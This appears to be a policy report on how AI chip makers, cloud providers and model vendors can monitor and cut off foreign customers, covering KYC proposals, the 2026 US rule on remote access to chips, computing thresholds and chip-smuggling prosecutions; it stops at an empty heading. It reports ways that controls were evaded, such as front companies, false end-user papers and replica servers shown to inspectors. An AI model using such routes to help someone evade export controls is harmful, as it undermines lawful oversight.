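# How far AI suppliers can enforce safety rules on users abroad

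## What AI suppliers sell abroad and what control they keep

Running a modern AI system takes specialised chips, data centres to house them and a trained model. Few organisations make all of these, so most buy at least one from other companies, called upstream suppliers. These include chip makers such as Nvidia; cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power over the internet; and model vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the use of models but keep the models themselves on machines they control or contract for. All five companies are American and have customers abroad.

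AI suppliers attach conditions to what they sell. Governments, especially the US government, add their own rules and increasingly expect suppliers to check who their foreign customers are. Regulators find this useful because a government cannot send inspectors into a foreign ministry, but a company at home may be able to switch off a service the ministry relies on. Whether the company can do so depends on what it sold.

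Suppose a foreign state's security agency wants an AI tool that picks out social-media posts by dissidents. It can buy chips and run an open-weight model on them, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. It can rent chips from a cloud provider and run the same model there. Or it can open an account with a model vendor and send in the posts for sorting. The tool does much the same job each way, but how much outsiders know about it and how much power they have to stop it differ a great deal.

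### Chips

The chip maker knows least about how the agency uses its product, because an agency with the servers in its own building needs nothing more from the manufacturer to run them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 reply to proposals for a remote off switch, flatly denies that the company's chips have one. Nvidia offers software for diagnostics and performance monitoring, but only with the user's knowledge and consent, so an agency can decline it. The maker can refuse the next order and, in principle, withhold software updates, but it cannot control chips it has already delivered.

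Nvidia argues that a switch the company could reach remotely would be a security risk, because an attacker could reach it too. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the traffic. Researchers later found fundamental flaws in the chip. The argument is strong against a hidden switch but weaker against an open condition of sale, such as a location check that the buyer knows about and accepts.

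Nvidia has since moved towards such checks. It says its Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program on the customer's servers to stream data about the chips to a monitoring service and to verify their integrity cryptographically. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "neoclouds" outside the United States, younger firms that mainly rent out AI chips, must now use the service to prove where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go wider and verify location through inspections, company attestations or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. The industry's trade association called these mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill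 Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in private that they could do it.

A location check can catch a chip in the wrong country, but it would reveal nothing about the dissidents, since the agency's chips may be exactly where the sales papers list them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, answers privacy worries by saying that the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing which models it runs or on what data. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. The bill would create a power to withdraw use of a chip, which chip makers now lack.

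### Rented computing

If the agency rents hardware instead, it usually does so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processors, storage and networking, and the customer installs its own software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes, layer by layer, what a provider can see. The provider collects names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses, much of which a customer can fake. It knows which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours because it bills for them, and the customer can hardly falsify this information. It measures power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service healthy. A customer can disguise these, though doing so would probably slow its work. By design, the provider does not normally keep or inspect the customer's code or data.

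The technical readings reveal something about the kind of work being run. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier trained on such readings distinguished between AI workloads of ten model types with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that the result would hold in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary far more. They also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

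Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish the agency's tool from a retailer's tool for sorting product reviews. Both would appear as a customer running a finished language model over a steady stream of text. Heim and colleagues would also examine only very large jobs, and sorting posts is probably not one of them.

In 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening the customer's content. The review supported parts of the reporting, and Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions. Smith also credited the newspaper's sources with information that Microsoft could not access. An earlier review,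 published that May, had found no breach of Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025).

A provider can cut off a customer more easily than it can tell when to do so. It controls the machines and can close an account, a step that Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible and already common. Picking out one offending model among a customer's many jobs is harder, because the provider would have to look at code or data. The provider also has no control beyond its own machines. Microsoft pointed out that it cannot see the software customers run on their own servers or the Israeli ministry's contracts with other cloud companies.

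### Models

A model vendor is much more directly involved in how its product is used. Its machines receive every post the agency wants sorted as a prompt and return every verdict as an output, so the vendor can examine both. Because the agency needs a new answer for each post, closing its account should stop the tool at the next request.

A supplier may not be able to recognize misuse from a single request. A polling firm could ask whether a post is hostile to the government, but ten thousand such requests with names and home towns attached are harder to explain as legitimate use. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of its strongest models for at least 30 days by default because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.

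An AI developer that sells through another company's cloud sees less of how customers use its models. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers who used it there had to let Amazon pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, keeps this content for up to 30 days and may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it. For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, whatever the customer's settings, so an agency using one would leave no archive of prompts to search if it later came under suspicion. AWS may still run automated checks and, according to its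 *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, reserves the right to suspend customers who break the terms or do not answer its questions, but the human judgement then falls to AWS rather than Anthropic.

Contracts that limit storage have a similar effect. Many businesses do not want a supplier to hold their prompts, and within three months of launch Anthropic was offering some corporate customers zero data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from corporate customers. The offer is temporary, and 30 days remains the default. Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time filters and enforcement systems still cover all traffic. OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring safety without storing prompts. Filters that check each request as it passes are well suited to catching somebody who asks for working malware, but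 less suited to catching the agency, whose requests look harmless individually.

### Three sources of rules

A supplier that cuts off the agency's access may be enforcing its usage policy, its regional restrictions or export law, which have different purposes.

A usage policy is the set of contract terms that restrict what a customer may do, wherever the customer is. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company applied them to a defence ministry as it would to any other customer. The usual penalty for a breach is loss of the service, and the supplier decides whether to impose it.

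A regional restriction is a supplier's refusal to serve users in listed countries or companies owned from those countries. It applies regardless of what the customer wants to do. It blocks an agency in a listed country that only wants to translate weather reports, but not an agency in an unlisted country that wants to track down dissidents.

Export control laws require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain places, users or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and sets technical thresholds above which a chip needs a licence. For years BIS did not count cloud services as exports, as the trade lawyer Scott Wise noted in January 2026. As a result, a company that could not lawfully receive a chip could still rent one over a network, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from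 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A November 2026 rule closes part of that gap by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) justified the rule by threats to national security, not by the treatment of dissidents.

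An agency in a country on good terms with Washington might buy its chips lawfully, and its country might not be on any vendor's list of excluded countries. The usage policy would then be the only restriction on the agency, and no government enforces that policy.

To enforce rules about who may use its service, a supplier has to find out who its customers are. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks also use, verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Heim and colleagues think such checks are feasible for customers who rent computing on a large scale. They add that a well-funded customer hiding its identity may call for the deeper inquiries that banks make into risky clients, down to the person or body that ultimately owns the company. A security agency that buys through a little-known contractor is one such customer. KYC checks also happen mainly at sign-up,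 so a truthful answer about purpose then is no evidence of what the agency does months later.

### A four-factor test

For a supplier's rule to prevent misuse, several things have to go right in turn. The misuse has to run through that supplier at all. The supplier has to notice before the harm happens. The cut-off has to hold, so that the agency does not simply return under another name. And the agency must not recover the lost ability somewhere else. As a formula:

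Share of misuse prevented = (share that runs through the supplier) × (chance it is detected before the harm) × (chance the cut-off holds) × (1 − share of lost ability regained elsewhere)

Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 percent of attempts at a certain misuse go through the supplier, the supplier detects half of those in time, half of the resulting cut-offs hold, and users who stay cut off regain 60 percent of the lost ability elsewhere. Of 100 attempts, 80 would reach the supplier, which would detect 40 in time and permanently block 20. After allowing for what users regain elsewhere, this is equivalent to preventing about 8 attempts (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08).

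The product in the example is 8 percent, even though no single factor looks hopeless. Perfect detection would raise it only to 16 percent. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if a free open-weight model does the job just as well, the last factor and the product are both zero, however vigilant the supplier is.

The factors are not independent, and that can change the answer a great deal. The invented users could fall into two equal groups, both sending 80 percent of their misuse through the supplier. Careless users face a 90 percent chance of detection and a 90 percent chance that the cut-off holds, and they regain only 20 percent of what they lose. Skilled users face a 10 percent chance of each and regain everything. The averages are still 0.5 for detection, 0.5 for the cut-off holding and 0.4 for the share of losses not regained, but the share of misuse prevented is about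 26 percent, all of it among the careless. If the easily caught users instead regain everything and the others regain 20 percent, the share prevented drops to 0.3 percent. The formula is exact only if each factor is measured on just the cases left after applying the previous ones. Combining a detection rate from one group of users with a recovery rate from another can give a badly wrong answer.

The factors also affect one another. If a vendor detects more misuse, its most determined customers may switch to open-weight models, and a smaller share of misuse would then go through the vendor.

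The formula leaves out two benefits. The first is deterrence. An agency that expects to be caught may never open an account or build the tool, and suppliers will have no record of this. The second is what a supplier learns by watching an account, which can reveal whom the agency is looking for and who works for it. Heim and colleagues value a provider's records partly because they let investigators trace an incident to real people afterwards. But learning more usually means leaving the account open longer, and the sorting continues in the meantime.

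## Rules that require suppliers to check foreign customers

Where no rule applies, a supplier decides how much to find out about a customer. Since 2021 the US government has tried to limit that choice for companies that rent out computing power. A broad scheme of identity checks for foreign cloud customers, which began as a measure against hackers, has not taken effect. A narrower scheme under the export rules on chips has applied since 19 November 2026.

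Legal texts show what a supplier must ask and about whom, but not how carefully it asks or what it does when a customer lies. They also show which customers no rule covers, and the law does not require suppliers to check those customers at all. A security agency that wants to sort dissidents' posts falls outside nearly all of these rules.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It targeted hackers who rented servers inside the United States, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could follow. Those who bought through foreign resellers were even harder to trace. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreigners opening accounts. It also let Commerce restrict accounts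 held by particular foreigners, or by customers in whole countries, where it found a pattern of such attacks.

Two years later, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed the same kind of check, this time to oversee frontier AI. Egan and Heim reasoned that suppliers keep more control over computing they rent out than over chips they have sold. The checks would cover only customers renting enough computing to develop the most capable models, and officials would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt the scheme, since customers could otherwise avoid the American checks by renting elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim later wrote with Fist and colleagues,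 proposed that providers also verify that customers follow the rules and cut off those that do not.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told Commerce to add the idea to the unfinished rule on hackers, and Commerce published the combined proposal in January 2024. Had it taken effect, an American provider would have had to follow a written customer identification programme when the security agency opened an account. The provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and network addresses, work out whether the customer was foreign, and if so verify who it was and who ultimately owned it. An agency buying through a contractor would have had to disclose that it was behind the purchase or lie about it. The provider would also have had to make sure that its foreign resellers ran equivalent programmes, and to stop dealing with any that would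 not.

The proposal would also have required a provider to tell Commerce if it knew a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large model that could be used in cyber-attacks. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold at models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. The agency would not have appeared in these reports, because sorting posts with a finished model involves no training.

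The identity check would not have obliged a provider to turn the agency away either. It would have put a verified name on file, which investigators could use later, but the provider would still have decided whether to refuse the customer under its own usage policy, unless Commerce restricted that customer or its country. A provider with a good enough programme for detecting and deterring abuse could also ask Commerce to exempt it from the identification duty, so that it would monitor what customers do instead of checking who they are. Monitoring is more useful for a customer like the agency, whose papers may be genuine.

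Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and had issued no final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on returning to office in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect training reports. His own 2021 order still stands, so the identity checks have a legal basis, but Commerce has not put them into force. American providers must not serve people or organisations under US sanctions, and many screen names for that reason, but they have no general duty to find out who a foreign customer is.

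### A condition on chip sales to China

US export law gained a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement when the United States loosened its rules on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse licences for these sales. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The conditions for a licence include KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

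The condition requires a licensed buyer to screen its tenants because a Chinese data centre with a lawful stock of H200s could rent them to a military laboratory that BIS would never license directly. But the screeners work for the Chinese buyer, in a country where American officials cannot readily audit them, and the bureau's main sanction for a poor check is to refuse the next licence.

### How the November rule reaches rented chips

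The larger gap was that data centres outside China could rent chips to Chinese companies, because BIS did not count cloud services as exports. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by a Washington law firm, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS similarly held that a company exported nothing when it let foreigners use a program on its American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

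The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news digest, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is close to its effect on large customers, but the legal mechanism is different, and most of the rule's limits follow from that difference. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the bureau's old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The bureau still licenses the chip, but it now asks whom the chip's owner will serve.

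An advanced US chip stays under American export rules after it leaves the United States. A company needs permission to export it and, in some cases, to send it on to another country or transfer it within the country where it is. Under the export regulations, a change of use can count as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Japan buys 5,000 chips to serve Japanese companies. The new control does not apply to the sale. A year later, the operator agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The operator now needs a licence, even though no hardware moves, because it has put the chips to a controlled use. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the operator took no part in the original export.

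The control also applies to hardware built into other products. Export rules often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign-made product, but Morrison Foerster point out that nobody who knows of a prohibited use can rely on that allowance here. An operator who buys servers assembled in a third country is in the same position as one who buys the chips directly.

The rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. For foreign tenants, the rule thus gives the American government less control over chips in Virginia than over identical chips in Japan.

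### What counts as significant computing power

A licence is required when a data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to customers that the rule covers. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, widely used in AI data centres since 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is also about 15,800 each.

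Newer chips use up the allowance much faster. Nvidia's published speeds for the GB200, from its Blackwell generation, imply about 40,000 TPP per graphics processor. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a chip falls into the strictest category on speed alone at 4,800 TPP. Some slower chips also fall into it because they have high performance for their area.

| Chip | TPP each | Number that reaches 12,000,000 | Hardware |
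|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest chip controlled on speed alone | 4,800 | 2,500 | varies |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 eight-chip servers, or some 24 racks of four servers |
| Nvidia GB200 (per graphics processor) | about 40,000 | about 300 | just over four racks of 72 |

Four racks fit in a modest room and are a small installation by the standards of the companies that build the strongest models. BIS has treated larger amounts as harmless before. Under a 2025 exception for small orders, described in a notice to exporters titled *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a customer outside the embargoed countries could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. That is more than twice the November threshold and, according to the notice, well below what training the most advanced models requires.

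A cluster of 12,000,000 TPP performs at most 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second, so it would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, Biden's threshold for training reports. But models trained with far less computation can be very good. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 760 such chips could do the same work in about five months. BIS therefore has a case for setting the line where it did if the aim is to slow serious model developers.

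The threshold is far too high to catch other kinds of misuse. If one chip can process 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and a post plus the instructions for judging it takes 200 tokens, the chip can sort about 430,000 posts a day. At that rate, 700 chips can sort about 300 million posts a day, so a security agency could monitor a large country's social media and stay below the threshold.

The rule counts data centres together if they are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single whole. Two linked sites that each supply 8,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers count as one site supplying 16,000,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether regulators would count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves covered customers from the rest. The firm also recommends that companies comment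 on the threshold and the counting method before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

It also matters whether an operator must add its customers' use together. The introduction to the rule refers to power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies" in the plural. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put an operator over the limit if their use were combined, but none would come close if each were counted separately. On either reading, the total covers a single data centre or linked group, so the rule limits what one operator may supply without a licence but not what a customer may rent in total from unconnected operators.

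### Knowing the customer

The covered customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Country Group D:5 includes China (with Hong Kong counted as part of it), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and had 22 members in early 2025, according to Perkins Coie's list. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered.

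A company breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers on that scale. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness from evidence that somebody disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by leaving the ownership box on the form empty. An operator that asks sensible questions and receives a convincing forgery probably has no knowledge, and the liability then rests with the forger, who may be beyond the reach of enforcement.

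The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, including checks for direct and indirect ownership or control by anybody in the listed countries. This is wider than the headquarters test. A Singaporean company with no parent in China may still have a Chinese investor who controls it, and the exporter is supposed to find that out. In some cases, company registers don't make such ties clear. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia servers, as nominally Singaporean with deep ties to China. The phrase "direct or indirect access" also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, so an operator has reason to ask whether its customer is reselling.

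Customers may also design their own AI chips and order them from factories abroad. Factories and packaging companies must already presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country subject to licence requirements. Without this change, a Chinese company unable to rent Nvidia chips could have a foreign factory make chips to its own design.

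These checks all concern ownership, which suits a rule about countries. The exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, also requires an operator who relies on it to know what the customer is running, which cloud providers do not normally inspect. BIS exempts these systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. They use a lot of computing power at Chinese internet companies, so the exception may cover a large share of lawful demand. A customer could truthfully say at sign-up that it runs a recommender, then breach the rule days later by also training a language model on the same machines.

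### Existing customers and five more countries

Operators that were already renting significant power to covered customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Shipments already in transit on 19 November had a separate grace period until 21 December. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, though an application that takes longer than 90 days would have much the same effect.

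An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, which could lose access to the next generation of chips, but less so to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. By Wiley's account, export controls did not forbid such services before November, but an operator that applies for a licence has to describe in writing a business that the government may consider to have been unlawful already.

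BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips. It describes the five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", the movement of lawfully sold chips to forbidden buyers or places. This requirement has no 12,000,000 threshold and applies whoever the tenants are, so an exporter needs a licence even to sell a Brazilian bank a few servers for its own use. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

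Requiring a licence for everybody is blunter than a KYC check but easier to enforce, because customs officers can see where a crate is going but not who will log in to the machines inside it. The market reacted within weeks. According to Nanos and colleagues, the Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, banks had paused loans, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

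Much of this evidence is second-hand and covers less than three weeks, but it suggests that large suppliers obey a licensing rule quickly when they face the penalty themselves. An unknown part of the business counted in the figure was legitimate, and nobody can yet tell how much of the business will resume once licences are granted.

### What the rule leaves to the model vendors

In the November rule, BIS also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its export control on models themselves. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips, gave most countries a quota, and created an export classification, 4E091, for the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

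The repeal changes little for customers who buy access to a model through an API. The classification would have applied to sending someone a copy of the model's parameters. API customers send prompts and receive answers but get no copy, and BIS has traditionally not treated the use of hosted software as an export. Checks on foreign users of American models therefore come from the vendors' own terms rather than from a standing export rule. An order of June 2026 that closed two models to foreign nationals was an exception.

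The chip industry had strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told Commerce that the rule was poorly calibrated and covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The rule on rented chips partly addresses both complaints, because it sets a minimum size and exempts a use, but the licence requirement for the five countries addresses neither.

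### The case for going further

Supporters of the November rule see little sense in refusing to sell a company a chip and then letting it rent the same chip remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as the end of a loophole that China had used for years. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

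The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law behind the export regulations so that Commerce could control remote access to a listed item, as well as its export, re-export and transfer. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Under the act, Commerce could write rules for foreign customers of data centres inside the United States, even if no chip crossed a border or changed its use abroad. It would no longer have to work around its own opinions of 2009 and 2014, because Congress would have given it the power directly.

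The Act would expand what Commerce may regulate, but would not itself require providers to check customers. Commerce would then have to decide which customers providers must check, how much computing triggers a check, and what providers must ask. It could set a higher threshold than the present one, or none. It could also use the power for purposes closer to the security agency's case, if it could tie them to national security or foreign policy.

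The Senate had not passed the Act by early December 2026. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 and went no further. In mid-November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, another SemiAnalysis piece, that the Act or something similar would probably advance. Three weeks later, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the laws "on the way". The November rule could make passage more or less likely. Senators who wanted the loophole closed may think BIS has already closed it, while those who notice the American data centres may not.

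Industry critics mostly accept some restrictions but object to their design. Patel and colleagues describe themselves as strong believers in certain controls, but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests and that politicians have not thought through the consequences. This worry is strongest for customers who can buy elsewhere. If an Indonesian company with no Chinese connection must wait for a licence, it has a reason to consider Chinese chips. If it buys them, the United States loses both the sale and whatever the supplier would have learned about the buyer. Supporters can answer that Chinese chips are scarce and that BIS can approve harmless buyers quickly, but both answers depend on how fast the licensing office works.

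There is some doubt about who will interpret the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS licensing officers will still have to decide what counts as linked, or as a recommender, and companies will ask them first.

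### Duties outside the United States

American suppliers serve foreign customers partly from abroad, so other governments' rules could fill some of these gaps. So far those rules mostly cover goods. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. The permit requirement helps against smuggling but does not cover a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Johor. Singapore's foreign minister told parliament in 2025 that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies there to take them into account. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, brings data centres under security regulation, but it requires them to protect their services from attack, not to vet users.

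The United States is pressing other governments to do more. Under the November rule, BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export system. It could also add companies involved in evasion to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export without a licence. A government that wants to keep its chip supply therefore has a reason to introduce its own checks on the customers that concern the United States.

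Of the texts discussed here, only the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation addresses the security agency's purpose. If an exporter's own checks reveal that a customer intends to use cyber-surveillance technology for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter must notify the authorities, which decide whether to require a licence. However, the regulation defines such technology as items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people. That definition may cover a purpose-built tool for tracking dissidents, but it almost certainly excludes a general-purpose chip, a rented server or an account with a language model.

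## Smuggling cases and estimates of diverted chips

A chip maker that cannot switch off a delivered chip can punish a buyer who breaks the conditions of sale only indirectly, by refusing further orders, withholding spare parts and repairs, or reporting the buyer to the authorities. Withholding repairs is less effective because other firms also repair the chips. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that US law barred from China. Enforcement against diversion therefore falls mostly to investigators and prosecutors. Their cases give the most detailed evidence of how chips are diverted, but cover only the schemes that were discovered.

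### Prosecutions

The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The departments also reported an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties since the Biden administration, though that figure covers all export-control cases.

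One of the smaller cases began with Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a real-estate front. Prosecutors say the group behind it sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two later shipments of newer models.

A larger investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to guilty pleas in October 2025 from a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, according to the Department of Justice. CyberScoop, which obtained the court documents, puts the number of chips at more than 7,000. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, reports that prosecutors also charged the heads of two technology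 companies, one in Virginia and one in New York, and accuse them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics business. The guilty pleas settle the main facts of Hsu's own part, while the Supermicro and Lui cases below rest on allegations.

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its founders, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside "fixer". According to Fortune (2026), the two Supermicro men allegedly found buyers in China, then had executives at a Southeast Asian company order the servers, with false documents naming that company as the end user. The Department of Justice says the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May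 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's warehouses. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the accused had filled them with nonworking replica servers, while the real machines were already in China. The accused allegedly also set out to deceive a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. If the allegations are true, an on-site visit, the most direct check a supplier can make, failed because the staff saw equipment that looked right where they expected to find it.

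In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. He is charged with conspiracy to break the export rules, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to the Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026). The FBI alleges that Lui sold servers worth more than $300 million to the Chinese government. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that the scheme ran from 2023 through 2024 and that the goods went through Malaysia and Singapore. The arrest came almost two years after the last server purchase.

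Prosecutors usually don't disclose what first alerted them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often suppliers report smuggling. The cases do show that a supplier's own staff can be part of the problem, and a customer check does little good if the person carrying it out wants the sale to go through. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including Supermicro employees, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

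Prosecutors often give the value of the hardware instead of the number of chips. In those cases, the table estimates the number of chips from the value, assuming an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000.

| Case | When the chips moved | Rough number of chips | Charges or plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa front company | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 | November 2025 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | over 7,000, including attempts | October 2025 |
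| Supermicro servers | late April to mid-May 2025 | 8,000 to 14,000 | March 2026 |
| Lui | 2023 to 2024 | 5,000 to 8,000 | October 2026 |

The four cases involve roughly 20,000 to 30,000 chips in total. Faisal's total of $974 million appears to include only part of what the Southeast Asian company bought, the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors tie to those few weeks. Including all of the company's purchases would bring the total to nearly $3 billion.

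Faisal notes that in every case the smugglers bought the chips legally from American suppliers and diverted them further down the chain. The diversion therefore happened after the check at the first sale. Except for the shipments it stopped in the Tampa case and Operation Gatekeeper, law enforcement reached the smugglers only after the chips had gone. Arrests can prevent further shipments and deter other smugglers, but they do not recover servers already in Chinese data centres.

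### Estimating the total

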